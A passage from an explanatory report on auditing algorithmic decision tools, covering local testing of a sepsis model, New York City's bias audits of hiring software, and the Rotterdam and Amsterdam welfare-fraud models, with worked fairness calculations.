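The auditor therefore needs a test at the hospital itself. Epic itself tells customers, in its post *For Clinicians, by Clinicians*, that predictive models need analysis and tuning for the place where they will be used. Mass General Brigham provides a good example. Before deciding whether to use the alarm, the health system retrained the model on about 250,000 encounters from 2023, ran it on new patients the following year with the scores hidden, and compared the scores with what happened to the patients. Amsterdam likewise piloted a welfare-fraud model before deciding on its future.

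Such a test needs more patients than one might expect, because sepsis is uncommon. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60 percent to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, the hospital needs

n = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 369 cases of sepsis

If 3 percent of patients develop sepsis, that means following about 12,300 patients. A large health system sees that many in a few weeks, but a small hospital might need a year or more and might have to pool results with similar hospitals.

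One successful test would not be enough to show that the model will keep performing well, though it might be enough for an automated control that follows fixed rules. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in performance over about six months, which is reassuring, but the study was short. The hospital should repeat the test after retraining the model, opening a new ward or changing its laboratory routines, and should regularly check the share of correct alerts between tests.

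### Reliance on suppliers in British finance

Wong and colleagues report that hospitals often introduce prediction tools without testing them locally. Banks and insurers also buy much of their AI from outside suppliers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey, conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, in which 86 percent of the 196 responding firms used AI. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 39 percent of the firms' AI systems, up from 33 percent in 2024. Among the systems firms considered most important to their business, the share rose from 35 to 53 percent. The regulators caution that this survey and the 2024 one covered different firms and had a different scope, so part of the increase may not be real.

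Some firms know little about the AI they have bought. In the new survey, 34 percent said limited transparency into external systems constrained their use of them. In the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 46 percent said they only partly understood the AI they used.

Of the 105 firms that answered the full 2026 survey, 94 percent had company-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems. A bank that buys a credit model and neither monitors nor reviews it could show an auditor its policy and the supplier's test results, but it would have no evidence of how well the model predicts defaults among its own customers.

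## Published statistics: New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021), which requires some employers to publish figures on how their hiring software treats different groups of applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The auditors have to measure outcomes, which the Dutch review of documents did not do. But many of the published figures leave out people whose race or sex is unknown, some combine several employers' applicants, and a few come from invented data.

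### What an audit must report

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or artificial intelligence to score, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. The city's final rule narrows this to tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weighs more heavily than any other criterion, or uses to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. The law therefore does not cover an employer that gives the software's score the same weight as an interview.

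Every year, the employer needs an audit from someone who has not helped to develop, distribute or use the tool and has no job with, or financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. The auditor calculates two figures for each group:

selection rate = applicants who advance / all applicants in the group

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

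Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 for women.

US enforcement agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though it is not the legal test for discrimination. The women in the example are exactly at 0.8, and if one fewer had advanced, their ratio would be 0.78. With only 100 people in each group, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating the law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

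Some tools only score candidates. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. This share, called the scoring rate, replaces the selection rate in the impact ratio.

The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined, which gives 23 ratios in the city's worked examples. The auditor can exclude from the ratios any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The employer must post a summary on its website, including the source of the data and the number of applicants of unknown race or sex. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

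### What 116 audits contained

The city keeps no public collection of the audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months looking for them on employers' careers pages, in job adverts and privacy policies, and on auditors' websites. They made permanent copies because some employers and auditors replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address. They found 44 reports, published by 31 organisations between July 2023 and early November 2024. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one type of position.

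| Finding | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| Date of the tool's first use not found | 86% |
| Job or position not identified | 62% |

The 53 percent is less alarming than it looks, because an audit with 23 ratios is counted even if only one of them is low. When the researchers treated the breakdowns by sex, by race and by both as separate sets of results, 23 percent of the sets included a ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from a breakdown by sex alone. In 41 percent of the low results, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

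Very small groups can produce low ratios by chance. One of the city's own examples is an imaginary tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". In it, 14 of the 23 ratios are below 0.8, and the lowest, 0.33, is for a group of 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median. A fourth woman above the median would have raised the ratio to 0.44. One of the two groups that the others are compared against has only four members. An auditor should not conclude much from any of these ratios without testing whether chance could explain them.

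Ratios above 1 should be impossible, because each group's rate is meant to be divided by the highest rate. They arose because some auditors chose a different comparison group. One apparently used the group with the highest selection rate among those that made up more than 2 percent of the data. This choice can change whether a group's ratio is above or below 0.8. If a very small group has a selection rate of 0.60, a large group 0.50 and a third group 0.42, the third group's ratio is 0.70 against the small group but 0.84 against the large one.

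Even a correct ratio can mislead someone who doesn't know what the tool does. HackerRank, which sells coding tests, published audits of software that detects plagiarism. The "selected" candidates were apparently the ones the software flagged, so a high selection rate was bad for a group. Gerchick and colleagues left the tool out of their analysis of ratios.

### Other employers' applicants and invented ones

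The city's rule normally requires audits to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool assessed real candidates, and 75 percent of the reports did. But the records may come from several employers. An employer can publish an audit based on these pooled records if it has given its own data to the auditor or has never used the tool.

Suppose ten employers use the same tool, and each has 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine of them advance 50 men and 50 women. The tenth sets a higher threshold for a different kind of job and advances 50 men but only 25 women, so its impact ratio for women is 0.50. In the pooled data, 500 of 1,000 men and 475 of 1,000 women advance, a ratio of 0.95. The tenth employer may lawfully publish that pooled figure. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in a report came from the employer that had posted it.

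The use of the median causes a similar problem. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the audit reports a ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 applicants with the highest scores, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.05 / 0.15, or about 0.33. The published ratio would be correct under the rule, even though the employer did not use the median to decide whom to interview.

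The researchers found rows in different employers' reports with the same tool, group and number of applicants, and usually the same impact ratio and dates. They call these "silent duplicates". Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from HireVue, a vendor of video interviews and assessments, probably included results from the same analyses. DCI Consulting Group carried out every audit in which duplicates appeared. Pooling data across employers is lawful and a plausible explanation, though the researchers could not establish the cause. Anyone who treats two such reports as independent evidence that a tool is fair may be counting one analysis twice.

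Another 16 percent of the reports used test data, and the researchers could not identify the type of data in the remaining 9 percent. The rule allows test data when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. Some of the audits with test data used scores from a Python function that generates random numbers. If the function treats every group alike, about half of each group will score above the median, so with enough applicants all the ratios will be close to 1 whatever the real tool does. Another audit used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate. Audits like these provide no evidence about the tool, even if the arithmetic is correct.

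Repeating the audit every year has not helped much so far. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of those seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier report. The reports gave few details about the tool's version, so if a ratio changed, a reader could not tell whether the software or the applicants had changed.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

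Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the required calculations exclude those applicants. Several audits lacked this information for far more applicants than they had it for. The rule requires the employer to disclose how many applicants are excluded for this reason, so an outsider can work out how much they could change the results.

Gerchick and colleagues do this by supposing that all the unknown applicants belong to the group in question. If a is the number of known applicants in the group, s the number of those selected, and x the number of unknown applicants, then

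s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

The lower limit is the selection rate if the software rejected every unknown applicant, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio.

Return to the women in the earlier example. The software selected 40 of 100 known women, and the top group's rate is 0.50. Now add 50 applicants of unknown sex:

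- Lower limit: 40 / 150 ≈ 0.27, and 0.27 / 0.50 ≈ 0.53
- Upper limit: 90 / 150 = 0.60, and 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2

The employer would report 0.80, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. At the upper end, women would be the most selected group. (The formula keeps the men's rate at 0.50. If some of the unknown applicants were men whom the software selected, the women's ratio could be slightly lower still, at about 0.52.)

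When the researchers applied the formula to the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70 percent of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. Each lower limit is a worst case that assumes all the unknown applicants belong to one group. The researchers consider this unlikely, so the result does not show that 70 percent of the actual ratios are below 0.8.

They also tried the milder assumption that the unknown applicants divide between groups in the same proportions as the known ones. In the example, 25 of the 50 would then be women, and the range would narrow to between 0.64 and 1.04. Under this assumption, 28 percent of the published ratios could fall below 0.8. The assumption may be too mild, because earlier work, as the researchers read it, suggests that people who withhold this information differ from those who give it.

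An auditor can narrow the range without asking anyone for their race or sex, because the employer knows how many of the unknown applicants advanced. If 20 of the 50 did, the lowest possible rate for women comes from assuming that all 30 rejected unknown applicants were women, which gives 40 / 130 and a ratio of about 0.62. The highest comes from assuming that all 20 successful ones were women, which gives 60 / 120 and a ratio of 1. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report selection rates for unknown applicants, but the law does not require it.

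### Employers that publish nothing

Most employers in the city have published no audit. Soon after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported finding audit results from only five companies. Wright and colleagues then had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. By late 2024, Gerchick and colleagues could find audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

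None of these counts measures how many employers break the law. An employer may have no audit because it doesn't use such a tool, has never heard of the law, or has decided that its recruiters don't give the score enough weight for the law to apply. Two companies using the same model can therefore have different duties. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

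The employers who publish may also be an unusual group. Wright and colleagues calculate that a company that used an unaudited tool every day for a year would owe at most $547,500 in city penalties. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a low published impact ratio could help someone bring one. A company with bad results therefore has a reason to withhold them, or to give the tool less weight so that the law no longer applies. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 percent of the impact ratios were above 0.8. This may be because most tools treat groups similarly, or because employers with worse figures kept them private.

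### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit concluded that the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had no effective system to enforce the law.

The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Nobody has yet confirmed the violations, and one company may account for several, but the gap between the two reviews is still large. The department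 had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

Complaints were also a poor source of evidence. The auditors posed as members of the public and called the city's 311 line to report a hiring tool, but 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Applicants also have trouble spotting violations, because someone who was never notified may not know that software scored them.

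Timko and Schmidt give the fullest account of the audit and the city's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI, the firm behind the duplicated results, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. They report that the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and said limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to monitor the yearly deadlines, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to look into why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to investigate all the potential violations in the audit.

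The department's claim about widespread non-compliance is weak because of how it chose the 32 companies. It took them from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with public audits, so the sample could not include a company that used a hiring tool but published no audit.

As with sales missing from a company's books, the department would need a source that includes the missing cases, such as vendors' customer lists or employers' software invoices. The Comptroller's staff tried something similar by searching federal discrimination cases and consumer-protection complaints for companies that sold or used hiring tools. But an invoice proves only that an employer bought a tool. To find out whether the law applies, an investigator would have to watch recruiters at work and compare the scores with what happened to the applicants. If an employer's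 policy describes the score as one factor among many, but only 4 of the 1,000 applicants with scores below 60 got an interview, the software was probably making the decision.

Sources disagree on whether the department can investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to do so. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's auditors found that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it.

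### Is a narrow measure better than none?

Supporters of the law can reasonably argue that it was meant to produce a few simple numbers that anyone can read, not to settle whether a tool is fair. Every employer calculates these numbers with the same formula, and job seekers had no such figures before 2023. A small employer can meet the requirement, and vendors do not have to reveal how their models work because the audits test outcomes. Gerchick and colleagues could criticise the audits in such detail only because the law had made employers publish them, and Wright and colleagues agree that it has increased public information about some tools.

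These audits are easiest to defend when they use data on the employer's own recent applicants and few of those applicants are of unknown sex or race. A low impact ratio in such an audit is a good reason to investigate further, and applicants and regulators could not have seen it without the audit. A high ratio is also useful, but it shows only that the tool selects groups at similar rates, not that it picks good candidates, since a tool that picked at random would score close to 1. The required audit also does not cover age or disability, two common grounds for discrimination in hiring.

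While the city was drafting its rules, the research institute Data & Society wrote in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the law was meant to make employers account for "how their systems behave toward the actual population of job seekers". Many of the published audits fall short of even this modest aim. Pooled data can obscure how a system behaves toward those job seekers, and random scores give the public no information about it. The figures are also not reliably comparable, because auditors chose different comparison groups and the median hides the thresholds that employers use.

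A poor measure can also be worse than none if people trust it. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group and the number whose group was unknown. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

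Much of this could be fixed while keeping the simple formula. An employer knows its own applicant numbers and threshold, so it could publish the ratio at that threshold next to the pooled one. Small employers would still need pooled data because they have too few applicants in each group to show a pattern. Gerchick and colleagues also want a central public collection of audits, version numbers for the tools, and a rule requiring employers to register an audit before using a tool. Registration would make missing audits easier to spot, but only among employers who admit that the law applies to them.

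### Changes in 2026

New York City has not yet adopted these proposals. Its *Local Law 25 of 2026* instead requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not they intend it, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026) in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*. This gives Illinois the criterion that New York City's law lacks, but the amendments they describe do not require an audit to show whether an employer meets it. Connecticut's new law, whose rules on hiring tools take effect in October 2027, requires notices to applicants and employees but not bias audits, although courts may consider an employer's own tests.

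Changes in federal policy could affect the New York audits more directly. The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that several federal agencies adopted in 1978. NT Lakis reports in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* that the Department of Justice concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines' approach to disparate impact conflicts with federal employment law. The government's personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted on 8 December to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the 0.8 threshold, but that employers remain liable for disparate impact. New York auditors can still calculate impact ratios because the city's rule contains its own formula,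 but readers would lose the usual benchmark for judging them.

On the same day, the EEOC also voted to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Local Law 144 takes its demographic groups from the federal form used for those reports, so the city may have to write its own list of groups. If employers stop asking applicants for this information in response, future audits will have more applicants whose race, ethnicity or sex is unknown, and even wider ranges.

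## Testing the model itself: welfare-fraud scoring in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

New York's auditors mostly work from records of decisions that a hiring tool has already made. Anyone who holds the model can feed it invented cases, such as the same person twice with only the sex changed. In 2023 journalists did this with a model that Rotterdam had used to select welfare recipients for fraud investigations. The city's court of audit had warned two years earlier that the model might be biased. Amsterdam, meanwhile, was trying to build a fair model for a similar task. The city measured and corrected bias before the launch, but the errors fell on different groups once the model handled live applications.

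### How Rotterdam chose whom to investigate

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare, and every year the city selects some of them for investigation. From 2017 to 2021 it chose many of these people with a machine-learning model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture. The model scored each recipient from 0 to 1 for the risk that something was wrong with their benefit. The city ranked everyone by score and referred people in the top 10 percent for investigation, about 1,000 a year on average. It chose others at random or through themed checks, for example of all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

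Some investigations involved only bank statements and proof of address. In others, investigators visited people's homes and reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to a reduced benefit or a large repayment demand.

The city trained the model on people it had investigated before, each labelled as fraud or no fraud, but the fraud label covered any "illegality", including a failure to report a change in income or living situation. People who struggle to read official letters may well make more such mistakes, so a model could predict the label correctly and still lead the city to investigate people for fraud when they needed help with a form.

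Accenture, which supplied the system, promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" in a white paper, and city alderman Richard Moti told a Dutch broadcaster that there was "no bias in both the input and output", according to the Pulitzer Center.

### What the auditors concluded

The city's internal audit department examined the model first. According to the government's answers to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (2021), the department found that staff had thought carefully about how to prevent bias. It noted that the inputs contained no legally protected characteristics such as nationality, and that staff screened the output to avoid unnecessary investigations.

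The city's independent court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, was more critical. Its April 2021 report, *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), drew on documents and interviews. The court found that the city had no complete list of its algorithms, had given nobody overall responsibility for them, and did not evaluate whether they worked better than older methods. For the fraud model, the court could not trace how staff had made the ethical choices, and recipients could not see what part the model had played in their selection. The court also warned that the model might produce biased results, for instance by using low literacy as a proxy for ethnic background, and that the city had done too little to prevent this. The city accepted all six of the court's recommendations.

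Some of these findings may reflect poor records rather than checks that were never done, as with the Dutch police system. The city later said that it did check whether its variables were discriminatory. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the government agreed with the court only that the city should record those checks better.

A warning about possible bias is also easily mistaken for a finding of bias. FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union and a civil-rights coalition, wrote to the city council that people with low literacy automatically rise up the list of suspects. In its own summary, the court described only a chance of bias. Someone had to run the model to find out whether it had this effect and how large the effect was.

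### Changing one attribute at a time

The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, working with the magazine *WIRED*, spent nearly two years obtaining the material. Rotterdam released the source code, the list of variables, its own performance reports and eventually the trained model, but withheld the training data on privacy grounds. It instead sent charts of each variable, in a file that also contained the training data without names or postcodes. The city confirmed that this was a mistake. The journalists kept the data for their analysis and promised to delete it after publication.

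In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues found that Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine with 315 input variables. This kind of model begins with a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. Each later tree corrects the errors that remain. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees with up to nine questions each, and it added their results to produce the score.

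Nobody could work out the model's behaviour by reading its 500 trees, so the journalists ran two tests. In the simpler one, they compared the scores of real groups in the training data, such as men and women. They counted a group as over-represented if more than 10 percent of its members were in the top tenth of scores.

For the other test, they made two copies of the data, setting everyone's sex to male in one and female in the other. They left the remaining 314 variables unchanged and scored both copies. Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and a woman's record scores 0.61. If the same record scores 0.59 with sex set to male, the model would flag her only because she is a woman. Comparing the two scores for every person gives the average effect of the sex variable itself.

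| Attribute | Real groups compared | Only this attribute changed |
|---|---|---|
| Has not passed the Dutch language requirement | Flagged almost 2 times as often | Flagged more than 1.5 times as often |
| Parent | Over-represented by a factor of almost 1.7 | Over-represented by a factor of 1.09 (one child) |
| Woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher, flagged 1.25 times as often |

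For parents, most of the effect disappears in the second test, because parents also tend to have other characteristics that raise the score, such as a past relationship. For women, the effect grows, because other characteristics more common among them partly offset the penalty for being female. An auditor needs both columns, because the first shows which groups the city would flag more often and the second shows how the model uses the attribute.

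Age had the strongest influence of any variable. Changing only age moved the average score from 0.45 for the oldest people to 0.559 for the youngest. Language also had a large influence, since about 20 variables recorded some aspect of it. When the journalists changed the variables for Dutch proficiency together, the model flagged people with poor Dutch 2.22 times as often as people with good Dutch.

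Testing one attribute at a time can miss how the model scores people who have several of them. Nobody can test every combination of 315 variables, so the journalists chose combinations that resembled people they had interviewed in Rotterdam. When they gave everyone in the data the characteristics of a migrant mother, more than 26 percent of the records crossed the high-risk threshold, over five times as many as when they gave everyone the characteristics of a single Dutch man.

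Auditors already use a similar technique. Compact's *Thorough model validation helps create public trust* describes how KPMG reruns a client's risk model with slightly altered or extreme inputs to see whether the results are stable. The journalists altered the inputs to look for unequal treatment instead.

### What the tests could not show

The journalists never received the fraud labels, so they could not tell whether the people the model flagged had done anything wrong. If young recipients did break the rules more often, a good model would give them higher scores. With the labels, the journalists could have checked whether men and women with equal scores broke the rules equally often, as the researchers in the American hospital study did with illness. That check would still have been inconclusive, because recorded fraud, like recorded crime, depends partly on where officials look.

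The training data also differed from the city's welfare population. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with around 21 percent in the city's random checks. Only 52 were under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880, so the model had learned to score young people harshly from very few examples. The exact ratios might therefore differ for the real population, although the journalists got mostly similar results from artificial data.

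Some of the altered records also described unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a small child. The city retrained the model every year, so the figures apply only to the version it used in 2020 and 2021. About 70 percent of that version's variables, including sex and language, were also in the 2017–2018 version.

### The same model, with and without a test

| Question | Rekenkamer Rotterdam, 2021 | Braun and colleagues, 2023 |
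|---|---|---|
| Does language put people at a disadvantage? | It may, through low literacy | Poor Dutch made a flag 2.22 times as likely |
| Did the city guard against bias? | Not enough | The code contained a test for bias, which the city said it had not used |
| Does the model work? | The city did not compare its algorithms with older methods | City documents put it 50 percent above random selection |
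| Why did the city choose these variables? | Nobody could trace the reasons | The model file does not record them |
| Can recipients learn why the city selected them? | No | The tests identify what raises scores, but only for someone who has the model |

The court had correctly identified language as a risk, and the journalists measured how large it was. Without a measurement, the court would have had to give the same warning even if poor Dutch had made an investigation only 2 percent more likely. The measurements also let the city rank its problems, and age was a much larger one than sex.

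The model's reported performance was poor. If random checks find a problem in 21 of every 100 cases, and "50 percent more accurate" refers to that share, checks guided by the model would find a problem in about 32. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's accuracy curve for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing".

The model file also showed that the internal audit had made a factual error. Sex was one of the inputs, and Dutch equal-treatment law protects it as it does nationality. An auditor could have discovered this by reading the list of variables, without running the model. According to Compact, Rotterdam nevertheless stated in its public algorithm register that the model processed no data that could lead to discrimination.

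The court's approach had the advantage of speed. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, long before the journalists published. *WIRED*'s story, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, links the decision to the court's findings. The city told the journalists that its own tests had found bias it could not remove, even after changing the selection of variables four times. A credible warning may be enough when an organisation is willing to investigate it.

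### Amsterdam's safeguards

Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019. It screened new applications for welfare, whereas Rotterdam's model scored people who already received it. A caseworker normally reads each application and sends doubtful ones to an investigator, and more than half of those investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped a model would flag fewer people and find more real problems among them, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

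Amsterdam took many of the precautions that Rotterdam had neglected, as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which shows how much each input contributes to a score. The model used only 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because postcodes can reveal ethnic background. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

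The city also consulted its data protection officer, an independent privacy commission and Deloitte, and all three approved. *Researchworthiness*, the system's official entry in the Algorithm Register, lists a privacy assessment and a human rights assessment, and says the team relied on the national audit office's framework. Staff were to check every flagged application and be trained not to trust the model too readily.

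The Participation Council, one of the groups the city consulted, represented welfare recipients. It persuaded the developers to remove some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the project. It argued that processing so much personal data was "disproportionate" when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

The Rotterdam test cannot detect bias by sex or nationality if the model does not use them as inputs, because changing them would not change the score. The model could still flag one sex more often through other inputs. To detect that, the city had to compare the model's errors between groups, which required knowing who belonged to each group and whose application actually had a problem.

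### Four ways to compare errors

Amsterdam obtained that evidence by running the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications that the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. In Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the journalists show how differently the same results look under four definitions of fairness:

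| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged (statistical parity) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing wrong who were flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who had nothing wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the last, where a larger share of the Dutch applicants it flagged had done nothing wrong.

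No adjustment can make all four measures equal across the groups while the model makes mistakes and the groups differ in how often their applications have problems. These figures imply that about 53 percent of the Dutch applicants and 40 percent of the non-Dutch applicants had no problems in their applications. Suppose the city flagged 35 percent of each group and was wrong about 40 percent of those it flagged. It would then wrongly flag 14 percent of each group, and three of the measures would be equal. But the false positive rate would be 14 / 53, or 26 percent, for Dutch applicants and 14 / 40, or 35 percent, for non-Dutch applicants.

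The data therefore can't determine which measure to use, so someone has to choose. Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is defensible, but an auditor should ask the city to make it before it sees the results and to publish the other measures too. Dutch experts have since been working on a national technical agreement that describes tests for profiling algorithms. TU/e's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) warns that lawyers and data scientists are still often unsure where such statistical tests overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

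### A correction that moved the errors

By the city's chosen measure, the first version of the model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14 percent more likely than women. The city had also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do. The caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

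The developers corrected the model by reweighting the training data, which means counting some past cases more heavily than others during fitting. Suppose the data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them worth investigating. To make the groups look alike, the developers can use these weights:

- Western and worth investigating: 50 / 40 = 1.25
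- Western and not worth investigating: 50 / 60 ≈ 0.83
- Non-Western and worth investigating: 50 / 60 ≈ 0.83
- Non-Western and not worth investigating: 50 / 40 = 1.25

Each group now counts as 50 cases of each kind, so the model is less likely to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as signs of trouble. Reweighting helps correct the bias if caseworkers had unfairly labelled too many of these applicants, but it makes the model less accurate if the difference was real.

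The correction worked on the old applications. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers in the city's tests. According to the public Algorithm Register entry, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

But reweighting changes how the model uses its inputs for every applicant. In a hypothetical example, two applicants have nothing wrong in their files, and the model flags anyone who scores above 0.56, the threshold Amsterdam used. A recent migrant with many past addresses scores 0.60, and a Dutch mother who has received benefits before scores 0.53. After reweighting, addresses count for less and earlier benefits for more, so the migrant scores 0.52 and the mother 0.58. The model still wrongly flags one applicant, but now it is the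 mother.

The first version of the model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened the gap. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially. The city could have found the effect on parents before launch, but it later confirmed that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

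### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Investigators followed up on the applications it flagged, this time with real consequences, and their findings provided new evidence of which flags were wrong.

The model flagged more people than the old process, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

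The excess of flags probably arose because the threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half the cases in the training data were worth investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal is harder to explain. The correction may have gone too far, or the applicants may have changed since 2022 (distribution shift).

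The gap could also be due to chance. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 14 percent of men, close to the earlier figure for Dutch applicants, and therefore about 17 percent of women. With 800 people of each sex, a gap at least this large would appear about 9 percent of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. By the earlier formula for comparing two groups, the city would have needed nearly 2,200 people of each sex for an 80 percent chance of detecting such a gap. The pilot is strong evidence that the city had not shown the promised equality, but weaker evidence that the model was biased against women.

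The city's own research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports more favourably that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. It publishes no figures to support the performance claim, so the journalists' account, which rests on counts of errors by group, deserves more weight. The evidence on bias is inconclusive, as the platform says.

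The journalists' figures have limits too. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals. When it repeated parts of its earlier analysis, it could not exactly reproduce its own results, although the conclusions stayed the same. Lighthouse Reports also points out that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there were no human decisions from the same months to compare it with. A better design would have sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers. Investigators could also have checked a random sample of the unflagged applications to estimate how many problems the model and the caseworkers each missed.

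### Why the city stopped, and who agreed

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. The city council backed the decision in April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

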